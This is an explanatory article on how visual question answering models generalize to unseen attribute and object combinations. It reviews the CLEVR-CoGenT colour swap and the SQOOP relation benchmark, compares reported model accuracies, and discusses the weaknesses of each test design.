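# Why in-distribution accuracy overstates how well visual reasoning models handle new attribute combinations

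## What a held-out test measures and what it leaves out

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. For example, a system shown a photograph and asked "How many slices of pizza are there?" should reply with the number. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task in *VQA*. They collected about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images, and about nine in ten answers were a single word. Short answers are easy to mark, so researchers mostly compare VQA models by accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly.

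According to *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018), nearly all VQA models of the 2010s followed the same pattern. One network, called an encoder, turned the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a second network did the same for the question. The remaining layers combined the two and produced an answer.

Raw accuracy means little by itself, because many questions have a likely answer. A model can reply "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" without the image. Researchers therefore train a question-only baseline, which never receives the image, to measure how much a system can guess from the wording. Agrawal and colleagues' best question-only network reached 50.4% accuracy, and the version with the image added reached 57.8%. On yes/no questions, adding the image raised accuracy by only about two points, from 78.4% to 80.5%. Newer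 models can still guess many answers. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a range of models answered 49–60% of 960 multiple-choice items correctly without the image, and 57–94% with it.

Withholding the image reveals when a model is guessing, but not when it uses the image and has learned the wrong thing from it. The ordinary test set can miss the second problem too.

### New images, familiar combinations

Colour is an attribute type, and red is one of its values. A combination is two or more values on one object, such as a red cube, or two objects joined by a relation, such as a letter A to the left of a letter B. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, which give 96 kinds of object.

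Researchers usually test a model by shuffling the data, training on one part and testing on the rest. CLEVR has 70,000 images for training, 15,000 for validation (tuning the model's settings) and 15,000 for the final test. Every test image is new to the model, and only about one in eight test questions also occurs in the training set.

Each scene holds at least three objects with random attributes, so the training images contain at least 210,000 objects. Each of the 96 attribute combinations therefore appears more than 2,000 times on average, and the chance that any combination is missing is practically zero. A test image shows these same combinations in new positions, under slightly different light, next to different neighbours.

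Shrinking the training set at random does little to remove its overlap with the test set. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from language, a set of 20,910 artificial commands called SCAN, which includes commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice". Even with 98% of the training commands withheld at random, the test commands without a conjunction still appeared in the training data about eight times on average.

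The usual test score is thus an in-distribution accuracy: accuracy on new items from the same distribution as the training data, which contain only combinations that the model has already met. Unseen-combination accuracy is accuracy on items that need a combination absent from training, although each of its parts was present. The parts have to be there, or the test would measure something else; nobody should expect a model to recognise spheres if it has never met one. The difference between the two accuracies, in percentage points, is the systematicity gap:

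**systematicity gap = in-distribution accuracy − unseen-combination accuracy**

A model with 95% accuracy on seen combinations and 80% on unseen ones has a gap of 15 points. Some papers subtract in the other order. *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two figures as an illustration and gives the gap as −15%. With either sign, the gap is hard to interpret without the accuracies behind it, because a model that gets half the questions wrong on both seen and unseen combinations has a gap of zero.

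### Is the object red?

Suppose every image shows one object, every question is "Is the object red?", and the training set contains only red cubes and blue spheres. A model could answer every training question correctly by checking the colour or by saying yes to every cube. Either rule would also score 100% on a held-out test, because the randomly split test set contains only red cubes and blue spheres too.

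On the new combinations, blue cubes and red spheres, the colour rule still scores 100%. The cube rule outputs yes for every blue cube and no for every red sphere, so it scores 0%. The two rules have identical in-distribution accuracy, but the systematicity gap is 100 points for the cube rule and zero for the colour rule.

Two further rules fit the same training data:

| Object | In training? | Correct answer | "Look at the colour" | "Say yes to cubes" | "Red and a cube" | "Red or a cube" |
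|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blue sphere | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Blue cube | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Red sphere | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

If a rule can depend only on colour and shape, these four are the only ones that fit the training data. The data determine the answer for two kinds of object, but each of the other two kinds could have either answer, which gives 2 × 2 possible rules. If the test has equal numbers of blue cubes and red spheres, the four rules score 100%, 0%, 50% and 50%, so a rule picked at random would score 50% on average, the same as random guessing.

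More varied training data, such as a set that includes blue cubes, eliminates only some of the wrong rules. "Say yes to cubes" and "red or a cube" both get blue cubes wrong, but "red and a cube" still fits every training image. On red spheres, the only combination left out, that rule scores 0% and the colour rule scores 100%. A million more pictures of red cubes, blue spheres and blue cubes would not distinguish the two rules. Training many models and keeping the one with the best validation score would not help either, because the validation images come from the same shuffle and so include no red spheres.

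If a yes/no question covers n kinds of object and m of them occur in training, 2^(n − m) rules fit the training data perfectly. For example, eight colours and three shapes make 24 pairs. If training leaves out one pair, two rules still fit, and one of them is always wrong about that pair.

Data never settle what a learner should do on unseen items, as Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) acknowledge in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. Even a new picture of a red cube differs in its pixels from every training picture, and some absurd rule fits the training set but fails on that picture. Every success on new data therefore depends partly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to settle on some of the fitting rules and not on others. A random split tests that bias on new pictures of familiar combinations. It can't show whether the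 learner has settled on the colour rule or the rule "red and a cube", because it contains no item on which the two rules give different answers.

The same difficulty arises for objects in relations, as Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Relational Structural Causal Models*. They consider traffic scenes in which signals, pedestrians and cars vary in number and arrangement. Suppose a car brakes if any of its signals shows "walk", except that one driver in five does the opposite. Under a second rule, with the same exception, a car brakes if an odd number of its signals show "walk". As long as each car has at most one signal, the two rules produce identical data. But if a car has two signals, both showing "walk", and nobody is crossing, the probability of braking is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. The proof shows that whatever process generated the data from the observed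 arrangements, some other process matches all of those data and differs on the unseen arrangement, so only further assumptions about the process can determine what happens there.

### Which rule a network settles on

How a trained network handles unseen combinations therefore has to be tested. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports a test close to the red-cube set-up. Image classifiers were trained on simple drawn shapes in three classes, each with its own colour, shape and size, so any one of these attributes was enough to name the class. They were then tested on mixtures, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another. The networks relied on colour far more than on the other attributes. Two of the three network types followed colour almost perfectly and scored 33.3% when shape counted as the correct answer, which is what a pure colour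 rule scores if every mixture counts equally. The third type, a residual network, also picked up some of the other attributes. The ranking of attributes hardly changed over ten random starts.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for colour to simplicity. Colour has a shorter description than shape, and far more settings of a network's weights implement simple rules than complicated ones. A network that follows colour after training on red cubes and blue spheres has no gap on the question "Is the object red?" but a gap of 100 points on "Is the object a cube?", so a small gap on one question is poor evidence about the gap on another.

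The work of Dasgupta and colleagues includes a counterpart to the training set with blue cubes added. They distinguish two kinds of learner. A rule-based learner uses as few attributes as it needs. Because a blue cube and a blue sphere have the same answer, it ignores shape and calls the red sphere red, as people typically do. An exemplar-based learner relies on overall similarity. The red sphere shares its colour with the red cubes and its shape with the blue spheres, so the evidence is tied, and the blue cubes don't break the tie because they share neither attribute with it.

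The networks tended to classify by resemblance to training examples. In one experiment, they classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the second attribute was whether the review contained the word "film". In training, reviews of one sentiment appeared both with and without the word, while reviews of the other appeared only without it. The networks scored 30.1% on the combination missing from training, well below chance, although every network had reached at least 80% on held-out reviews from its own training distribution.

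Networks trained without the word "film" scored 84% on the same test reviews, so training on the word with only one sentiment did more harm than leaving it out. Face photographs gave a similar result. A small network trained to tell men from women, with no blond men in its training data, classified about 60% of blond men correctly, and about 75% when the experimenters also removed the blond women. Adding a combination can therefore lower accuracy if it links an attribute to only one class. However, these were two-way classifications with a single missing combination, and they covered far fewer combinations than most VQA experiments do.

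A designer can also build a preference into the architecture. A neural module network assembles a separate network for each question from small trained modules, one for each sub-task. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "Is there a red shape above a circle?" One module locates red things and another locates circles. A third shifts attention to the area above the circles, a fourth finds where that area overlaps with the red things, and a fifth checks whether anything is there. Because the same "red" module serves every question about red things, the design favours rules that treat colour separately from shape, but it doesn't guarantee them. If the "red" module is trained only on red cubes, it can still learn to respond to red cubes rather than to anything red, so the ambiguity remains inside that module.

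### Systematicity, and three things that can be new

The ability to handle new combinations of known parts is called systematicity, a term from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument about the human mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". If people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, that would be a coincidence, because they could memorise any phrase without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the point to perception. They were willing to bet that hardly any animal could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but be unable to learn the reverse. They concluded that thoughts are built from reusable parts, and that neural networks, which need not represent such parts, don't explain why minds are systematic.

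Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) stress in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that the challenge was more about explanation than performance. A lookup table with an entry for every possible sentence would behave perfectly systematically, but nothing about it would explain why it has all the entries. VQA experiments measure only behaviour. If a model were as accurate on new attribute combinations as on familiar ones, that would answer a practical worry about the model but leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge largely unanswered.

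"New combination" also covers several different demands on a model, and a result for one doesn't carry over to the rest:

- **An attribute pair on one object.** The model has met rubber things and cylinders, but never a rubber cylinder. The difficulty lies in recognising a single object. Experimenters have to decide whether to remove the pair from the images alone or from the questions as well; Berlot-Attwell and colleagues remove it from both.
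- **A pair of objects in a relation.** Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, contrast a cup on a table, which people ask about daily, with a violin under a car. Each object can look entirely ordinary. The model has to find both and compare their positions, although no training question put the two together.
- **A question structure.** Here the images may contain nothing unusual. A model might have met the phrase "the same size as the sphere" only in yes/no questions, and then have to use it to pick out an object and name its colour.

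Even the hardest of these tests is modest by the standards of linguistics. Vegner and colleagues borrow a scale from the philosopher Robert Hadley, on which "weak" systematicity means using familiar words in new combinations but only in positions where they have occurred before, while "strong" systematicity means also handling them in positions where they have never occurred. By their analysis, tests with new attribute pairs reach only the weak level, because a colour in these images is always the colour of a surface and so never appears in a new role. Since the tests demand only weak systematicity, failing one is stronger evidence about a model than passing it.

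### Why the images are synthetic

Most of the controlled experiments use computer-drawn shapes because experimenters must know that a combination occurred nowhere in training before they can call it unseen. Checking this in photographs means inspecting every object in every picture. In drawn scenes, experimenters can exclude rubber cylinders, for example, by programming the generator never to place one and filtering out every question that mentions one. The check is usually impossible for large models pretrained on other people's data, and Vegner and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they train themselves.

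A second advantage of drawn scenes is that the software renders each one from a scene graph, a list of the objects with their attributes and relations. An experimenter can give a model the scene graph instead of the image, which Johnson and colleagues describe as giving it "perfect sight". The model's errors on new combinations will then disappear if they came from perception and persist if they came from reasoning.

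The drawback is that CLEVR covers a very narrow range of scenes. Johnson and colleagues point out that a hand-written program with all of CLEVR's shapes and colours built in might do well on it and be useless anywhere else, and they advise using the dataset alongside others.

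## Swapping the colours of cubes and cylinders: CLEVR-CoGenT

CLEVR itself came with an early test of new attribute combinations. Johnson and colleagues generated two more versions of the dataset, which differ only in the colours that cubes and cylinders can have. They trained models on one version and tested them on both. The test later became known as CLEVR-CoGenT, short for Compositional Generalization Test, and researchers were still reporting results on it in 2026.

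### How CLEVR generates scenes and questions

For each scene, the generator creates a random scene graph of three to ten objects, which the graphics program Blender renders. No two objects intersect, each is at least partly visible, and small margins between neighbours make it clear which is further left. An object counts as behind another if its position on the ground is further along the camera's line of sight.

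Each question has a functional program, a series of elementary operations that computes the answer from the scene graph. For "How many red things are there?" the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. The questions come from 90 families, each with one program template and about four English wordings. To write a question, the generator picks a family, fills in blanks such as colour and shape, and runs the resulting program to get the answer. It avoids questions with no definite answer, such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" when several cubes are to the right of the sphere. It also avoids useless detail, such as mentioning the sphere when the scene contains only one cube.

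The generator also discards some questions so that the possible answers within each question family are about equally common. A question-only network therefore scored close to chance on questions about a single attribute: about 12.5% for colour, 33.3% for shape, and 50% for size and material. It did a little better on other questions, reaching 60% on whether something exists, where chance is 50%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions may hint at the answer, because a scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube".

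### Conditions A and B

Models train on Condition A. Condition B swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders and leaves spheres alone:

| Shape | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | grey, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinders | red, green, purple, cyan | grey, blue, brown, yellow |
| Spheres | all eight colours | all eight colours |

The training set contains about 700,000 questions with their images and answers, according to *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (2022). Condition A contains 16 of the 24 pairs of colour and shape. Condition B contains the eight missing pairs and the eight sphere pairs already in the training set. Every colour occurs on two shapes in training, so a model has some evidence that colour and shape vary separately. Size and material vary freely in both conditions.

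Condition A leaves out 8 of the 24 colour-shape pairs, so 2^8 = 256 rules based on colour and shape answer "Is this a cube?" correctly for every pair it includes. Only one of those rules is also right for all the missing pairs. Networks that prefer colour to shape, as those of Scimeca and colleagues did, might well learn to recognise spheres by their outline, then call any other object a cube if it is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and a cylinder otherwise. This rule is always right in Condition A but wrong about every cube and cylinder in Condition B.

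### The first results, and how averages shrink them

The best of the original models used spatial attention, which weights each region of the image according to the question and bases the answer mainly on the regions with the highest weights. Its accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% in Condition A to 51% in Condition B, and the other models also did much worse in Condition B. Every model scored about the same in both conditions on the colour of spheres.

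Accuracy fell much less on questions about material. The attention model dropped from 90% to 81% on the material of cubes and cylinders, and the other models showed no gap. A red metal cube is just as new in these questions, but the training data included metal cubes and red metal objects. Neither colour nor shape predicts material in Condition A, so the models had no shortcut to learn.

Averaging over all three shapes would have understated the loss on cubes and cylinders. If a third of the colour questions concerned spheres, and the attention model scored 85% on those in both conditions, its average in Condition B would be (85 + 51 + 51) / 3, or about 62%. The 34-point drop on cubes and cylinders would then appear as a drop of about 23 points.

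Overall accuracy understates the loss further because it also includes questions about size and material. A model can even answer some questions correctly after misidentifying an object. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene in which both cubes are brown. A model that can't recognise the cylinder can still answer correctly. Most later papers report only overall accuracy on the two conditions, so the gaps between those scores probably understate how often a model misjudges a new combination.

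### A network that writes a program for each question

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, used CLEVR's programs to train a different kind of model. One network translates a question into a program, and a second runs the program on the image. The second is a neural module network with one module for each operation, such as selecting the red objects. With all 700,000 training programs, the model answered 96.9% of ordinary CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for paid human workers.

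For CoGenT, the model trained on 18,000 programs from Condition A and otherwise only on questions, images and answers. It scored 96.6% on Condition A and 73.7% on Condition B, while an improved version of the attention model scored 80.3% and 68.7%. The program-based model was more accurate in both conditions, but ranking the two by the gap between conditions alone would favour the attention model, which lost 11.6 points rather than 22.9.

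On questions about an object's shape or colour, the program-based model did no better than the attention model in Condition B, so its five-point lead there did not come from a better grasp of the new combinations. Johnson and colleagues were not surprised, because they reasoned that a model that never sees a red cube "has no incentive to learn" that "red" refers to a colour and not to a shape. That can't be quite right, because Condition A has both red spheres and red cylinders, so "red" cannot simply mean one shape. But a module that responds to red spheres and red cylinders, and ignores red cubes, would make no mistakes in training.

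Some of the gap may also have little to do with vision, because the colour swap changed how well a question's wording predicts its answer. The question-only network in the same study scored 55.2% on Condition A and 50.9% on Condition B, compared with 47.0% on ordinary CLEVR. This is probably because the word "cube" narrows the possible colours from eight to four in Condition A, and those four are all wrong in Condition B. A model that uses the image well should rely less on such hints, so the 4.3-point drop can't simply be subtracted from its gap.

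### Fine-tuning on Condition B

Johnson and colleagues then continued training the models on a small sample from Condition B, with 3,000 images, 30,000 questions and no programs. The program-based model's accuracy on Condition B rose from 73.7% to 92.7%, while the attention model's rose only from 68.7% to 75.8%. The program-based model needed only about 1,000 images to learn the new combinations. The researchers believe its modular design lets it learn a new meaning for "red" from little data.

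The recovery helps to locate the fault in the layers trained on Condition A. The first stage of the model's vision was a network pretrained on photographs, and its weights stayed fixed while the modules trained, so its features must already have carried enough information to recognise a red cube. The layers trained on Condition A had learned to use that information badly, and a small amount of data corrected them.

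Still, a high score after fine-tuning is no longer evidence about unseen combinations, because the model has now trained on red cubes. The same fine-tuning also cut its accuracy on Condition A from 96.6% to 76.1%, close to the 73.7% it had scored on Condition B before fine-tuning. This suggests that the model exchanged one set of shortcuts for another, since it would have been less likely to get worse at grey cubes if it had learned that "red" and "grey" name colours on any shape. The drop doesn't prove this, though, because neural networks often forget old material when they train only on new material. Johnson and colleagues expected that fine-tuning on both conditions together would reduce the loss.

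Two later models recovered equally fast on Condition B but lost different amounts of accuracy on Condition A. *FiLM* (2017) describes a network in which the question sets a multiplier and an offset for each layer of image features, strengthening some features and switching others off. After fine-tuning, the network scored 96.9% on Condition B but fell from 98.3% to 80.8% on Condition A. *Transparency by Design* (2018) introduces TbD-net, a module network whose modules pass each other maps of the relevant image regions. After fine-tuning, TbD-net scored 96.3% on Condition B and fell only from 98.8% to 96.9% on Condition A.

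TbD-net's overall score also does not fully reflect what it forgot during fine-tuning. For colour and shape pairs from Condition A, its probability of identifying an object's shape correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.77, although its overall accuracy on Condition A fell by less than two points.

If a practitioner knows which combinations are missing, a thousand images of them may be enough to fix the problem. But the number of combinations multiplies with each added attribute type, so collecting examples of every combination soon becomes impractical.

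### Seeing or reasoning?

TbD-net's records suggest that its errors on new combinations came from perception rather than reasoning, and mostly from failures to recognise shape. Before fine-tuning, the model's chance of identifying an object correctly was:

| Attribute | Pairs from Condition A | Pairs found only in Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Colour | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Random guessing among three shapes would be right a third of the time, so 0.22 is worse than guessing, as one would expect if the model often uses colour to tell cubes from cylinders. In one picture, the module for cubes found the grey and blue cubes but missed a cyan one and gave some weight to a brown cylinder. The module for brown found both a brown sphere and a brown cylinder, although the model had never trained on a brown cylinder.

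The original attention model, however, did badly on questions about colour. This may be partly because "What color is the cube?" requires the model to find the cube first. Its nine-point drop on material questions allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. If the model answers at random whenever it picks the wrong object, it has a 50% chance of being right about material and a 12.5% chance of being right about colour. It would then have to pick the wrong object about 22% of the time to lose nine points on material. That would lower its accuracy on colour by only about 16 points, but the actual drop was 34. On these assumptions, about half of the loss came from misjudging the colour itself, so the model probably used shape to infer colour as well as colour to infer shape.

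*Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs* (Shi, Zhang and Li, 2018) separated perception from reasoning more directly. Its model, XNM, answers questions from a scene graph, and was tested with both the true scene graphs and graphs built from objects detected in the image. With the true graphs, XNM scored 100% on both Condition A and Condition B when given the true programs, and 99.9% on both when it had to work out the program from the question. With detected objects, it scored 98.2% on Condition A and 72.1% on Condition B, and supplying the true programs raised the Condition B score only to 72.2%.

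Shi and colleagues show failures of the familiar kind, in which the model did not recognise purple cubes as cubes and classified objects as cubes or cylinders by their colour. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of CoGenT comes mostly from biased vision.

XNM's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because a true scene graph stores colour and shape as separate labels, always in the same order, and the part of XNM that reads an object's colour just picks out the colour label. The design therefore provides the separation between colour and shape that image-based models fail to learn. The result shows that correct perception is enough for a reasoner built this way. Other reasoners may still fail with perfect perception, and a 2026 test with true object properties examines this possibility in richer scenes.

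NS-VQA, a system from 2018, provides further evidence that the drop in accuracy comes from vision. It turns the image into a list of labelled objects and runs the question's program on that list as symbolic code. Shi and colleagues quote its accuracy as 99.8% on Condition A, the highest among the image-based module networks they compare, and 63.9% on Condition B, the lowest. Because the symbolic code applies the same steps to a red cube as to a grey one, most of the errors in Condition B probably came from wrong labels.

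Some visual tasks show a smaller gap. *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019) reports a test on CoGenT data in which models had to find the object a phrase describes. The gap was very small for models that located the object and larger for models that had to mark out its exact area. A description such as "the red cube" may be easier than a question about the cube's shape, because a model that recognises only the colour will often find the right object.

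### Later models

Since 2018, researchers have raised accuracy on Condition B considerably without closing the gap with Condition A. In *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2018) took the structure of each question from an ordinary grammatical parser instead of CLEVR's programs. Their network works up the parse tree, finding the image region that matches each word and passing the result to the word above. It scored 97.35% on Condition A and 83.50% on Condition B.

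*Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios* (Jaiswal, Roy and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPRM, a network that carries out several operations at once in each of a series of steps. Trained on Condition A, it scored 99.1% on A and 80.3% on B. After fine-tuning on B, it scored 98.2% on B and 98.0% on A, a drop of only 1.1 points on A.

Of these models, DEAL, introduced in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), scored highest on Condition B, with 88.2%, compared with 99.2% on Condition A. DEAL adds two goals to ordinary training. First, the internal representation of a concept should stay the same when the representations of other concepts change. Second, when training replaces some of the concepts in the input with others, the model's output should change to match.

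| Model | Training signal besides answers | Condition A | Condition B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model (2017) | none | 80.3% | 68.7% | 11.6 |
| Program-based model (2017) | 18,000 programs | 96.6% | 73.7% | 22.9 |
| FiLM (2017) | none | 98.3% | 75.6% | 22.7 |
| TbD-net (2018) | programs | 98.8% | 75.4% | 23.4 |
| XNM with detected objects (2018) | programs | 98.2% | 72.1% | 26.1 |
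| Dependency-tree model (2018) | grammatical parses | 97.35% | 83.50% | 13.85 |
| IPRM (2024) | none | 99.1% | 80.3% | 18.8 |
| DEAL (2026) | none | 99.2% | 88.2% | 11.0 |

Apart from the attention model, all of these models score within 2.6 points of each other on Condition A (96.6% to 99.2%), but they differ by as much as 16 points on Condition B. Access to programs during training doesn't explain which models do well, because the three that used programs score lower on Condition B than all the others except the attention model.

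Jaiswal and colleagues call IPRM's 80.3% the best result to date, but their table leaves out the dependency-tree model, which had already reached 83.5%. They also give FiLM's score on Condition B as 78.8%, but the network alone scored 75.6%. The higher figure requires an extra procedure that adds and subtracts the network's settings, like the word-vector analogy between "king" and "queen". To count cyan cubes, for example, the FiLM researchers took the settings for counting cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres.

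This trick applied to only a third of the questions in Condition B, but on those it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 80.7%. The network must therefore have represented colour and shape separately to some extent, even though it did not use that separation on its own. The trick requires knowing which combinations are unfamiliar, so that they can be replaced with familiar ones.

DEAL's score also needs careful interpretation, because the same network scored 84.3% on Condition B without its two additional goals, more than any earlier model in the table. Adding both goals raised the score by 3.9 points. The goal about matching answers gave most of that gain when used alone, raising the score to 87.1%, while the goal about stable concepts alone raised it to 85.2%. The network scored well without either goal partly because it uses an object detector and a language model that other researchers had pretrained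 on outside data.

Du and colleagues also report how accuracy on Condition B changes with the weight of each training goal. If they used those results to choose the weights, the choice would have favoured the model on combinations that were supposed to be unseen.

Their comparison also includes models they did not design. Transformer Module Networks, a later kind of module network, scored 80.1% on Condition B. LexSym, a method that creates additional training examples by exploiting symmetries between words, reached 85.9%. Among models pretrained on large collections of images and text, LXMERT scored 86.7% on Condition B, while MDETR scored only 76.7% despite scoring 99.8% on Condition A. The pretraining data may have included red cubes, so these scores are weaker evidence about unseen combinations than the scores of models trained on CLEVR alone.

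*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, concludes that program supervision, separated representations and additional data reduce the failures on CoGenT but don't eliminate them. The later results are consistent with this, since even DEAL makes about 12 errors per 100 questions in Condition B, compared with fewer than one in Condition A.

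### Weaknesses of the colour swap

Training questions may still mention the colour and shape pairs that are missing from the Condition A images. Johnson and colleagues limit the colours of objects in Condition A but describe no limit on what questions can mention. The training set could include "Are there any red cubes?" or "How many red cubes are there?", and in Condition A the answers are always "no" and "zero". Such questions would teach the model that red cubes do not exist, which is worse than teaching it nothing about them. *FiLM* describes a bias of this kind, in which the network learned that cubes are not cyan, because this helped it to fit the training data.

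A low score on Condition B could therefore reflect something false the model learned in training, an inability to combine familiar colours and shapes, or both. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues later avoided this problem by removing each held-out pair from the training questions as well as the images.

Another limitation is that CoGenT has only one split. The same eight pairs are always missing from training, and all of them combine a colour with a shape. The results can't show whether models would do better or worse if the missing pairs combined, say, a material with a shape. They also can't show how the gap depends on the number of combinations in training, which is always 16 out of 24.

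The split also makes it unusually easy for a model to infer shape from colour, because colour always distinguishes cubes from cylinders in the training data. If training left out only red cubes, colour would be a much poorer guide, and a model that relied on it would make many errors in training. CoGenT may therefore show a larger accuracy gap than a split that left out only a few scattered combinations. Repeated training runs, such as those behind DEAL's margin of ±0.4 points, measure how much the score varies by chance on this split, but not how much it would change on another.

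Venkataraman, Rao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can you even tell left from right?* that a test of new combinations should also exclude pairs of objects that appear together in training scenes, because a model may remember those pairs. By their count, the average CoGenT test scene contains 20.89 such pairs.

That number is less damaging than it seems. If every scene size from three to ten objects is equally common, the average scene contains 20.5 pairs, so the count appears to include practically every pair. But a pair that includes a red cube can't have occurred in Condition A, which has no red cubes. The count makes sense only if all cubes are treated as the same object whatever their colour, and the researchers do list CoGenT as having just three object classes. If colour counted too, only pairs of spheres could recur. With equal numbers of each shape, those make up a ninth of all pairs,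 or about 2.3 per scene.

The objection does hold for questions about position. A model tested on CoGenT has seen many cubes to the left of cylinders in training, so the test reveals little about whether it can apply "left of" to objects it has never seen together. Studies of relations between objects need a different design, and *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) uses CoGenT only to supplement other tests of module design.

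Venkataraman and colleagues propose a replacement, a dataset called UOUC with 380 classes of figures from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They divide the figures into ten groups. Each training scene contains figures from a single group, while test scenes combine figures from different groups, so no two figures in a test scene have appeared together in training. Recent VQA models did poorly on it. However, the figures and the camera are also rotated further in the test scenes than in the training scenes, so the new pairs may not be the only reason for the low scores.

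## Asking about pairs of objects never asked about together: SQOOP

Bahdanau and colleagues built a dataset called SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs) to test relations between objects. Its test set differs from its training set only in that the questions ask about new pairs of objects. The images in both sets look alike, and any two objects can appear together in a training image.

### The images and questions

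Each SQOOP image is 64 pixels square and shows five objects, chosen from the 26 letters and ten digits, at random positions. Each yes-or-no question consists of an object X, a relation and an object Y, as in "A left of B". The four relations are left of, right of, above and below. X and Y are always different, so there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

For every question, yes and no are equally likely, so a question-only baseline would score 50%. Both X and Y are always in the image, so a model can't answer just by finding them. If the answer is no, the generator also adds distractors so that X stands in the right relation to some other object, and some other object stands in the right relation to Y. For "A left of B", four of the five objects in a "no" image might be, from left to right, K, B, A and T. The A is left of something and the B has something to its left, as in a "yes"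 image, so a model that checks only one half of the question can't tell the two apart.

The distractors do leave another clue. In a "no" image for "A left of B", A always has at least two objects to its left. In a "yes" image, where the other three objects are placed at random, A has at most one object to its left 70% of the time. A model could therefore ignore B, answer yes whenever A is one of the two leftmost objects, and be correct about 85% of the time, on new pairs as well as old ones. This assumes that no letter appears twice. An accuracy below about 85% therefore doesn't show that a model compares the two objects.

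The difficulty depends on a number k. For each X, the experimenters pick k partners at random and train only on questions that pair X with one of them. The test consists of the remaining questions. The number of training examples stays at about a million, so a smaller k means fewer distinct questions with more images for each:

| k | Training questions | Share of all questions | Images per question |
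|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 2.9% | about 6,900 |
| 2 | 288 | 5.7% | about 3,500 |
| 4 | 576 | 11.4% | about 1,700 |
| 8 | 1,152 | 22.9% | about 870 |
| 18 | 2,592 | 51.4% | about 390 |
| 35 (control) | 5,040 | 100% | about 200 |

At k = 1, the first object in a training question determines the second. If A is paired only with B, a model can ignore the word "B" and still answer every training question about A.

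The split with k = 1 is also harder than it looks because many test questions put a word in a position it never occupied in training, which requires strong systematicity on Hadley's scale. Every object appears as X in training, but its partner is chosen at random, so about 13 of the 36 objects should never appear as Y. The expected number of such objects falls to about five at k = 2 and to less than one at k = 4.

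### Same training accuracy, different test accuracy

Bahdanau and colleagues compared general-purpose networks with neural module networks. Two of the general-purpose networks, a plain convolutional network and a relation network, did not learn the task even in the control version. The other two were FiLM, in which the question adjusts the image features, and MAC, which applies the same small unit 12 times. Each time, the unit puts attention weights on the words of the question and uses the result to set attention weights on parts of the image.

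In the control version, MAC and FiLM both had error rates below 1%. At k = 1, MAC got 13.67% of questions about the unseen pairs wrong, and FiLM got 34.73% wrong. MAC's error rate on its training questions was only 0.17%, about 13.5 points lower than on the unseen pairs. A module network with its modules arranged as a tree made almost no errors at any k.

Training on more pairs reduced errors, but slowly. MAC's average error rate was still 9.21% at k = 2. It fell to 0.53% at k = 18, when training included more than half of all questions. Even then, some runs of MAC and FiLM had error rates of about 2%, which Bahdanau and colleagues count as a failure because the questions are so simple.

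### Why a tree generalizes and a chain does not

The module networks in this experiment have three modules for each question, one for each word. Bahdanau and colleagues connected them in different ways. Take the question "A left of B":

- **Tree.** The A module and the B module each receive the image. The "left of" module receives both of their outputs.
- **Chain.** The A module receives the image, the B module receives only the A module's output, and the "left of" module receives only the B module's output.

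In the tree, the A module receives only the image, and its settings depend only on the word "A". It therefore does the same thing in every question that mentions A, whether A comes first or second. The "left of" module has to work with the outputs of all the letter and digit modules, which is easiest if they share a format, such as a map of where the object is. If training has produced such maps, "A left of G" poses no new problem, because the A and G modules produce their usual maps and the "left of" module compares two positions as usual. Bahdanau and colleagues designed the tree with this division of labour in mind.

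In the chain, the B module never receives the image, so the A module must pass on both the position of A and enough of the picture for the next module to find B. At k = 1, the next module in training is always the B module when A comes first, so the A module can use a format that only the B module can use, or even find B itself. When the test question is "A left of G", the G module receives an input unlike any it received in training.

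The results match this account. Chains learned the control version with little difficulty, so they can represent the task. On unseen pairs they scored barely above chance at k = 1 and still did badly at k = 18. Giving all three modules in the chain direct access to the image raised accuracy to about the level of MAC and FiLM, well below that of the tree.

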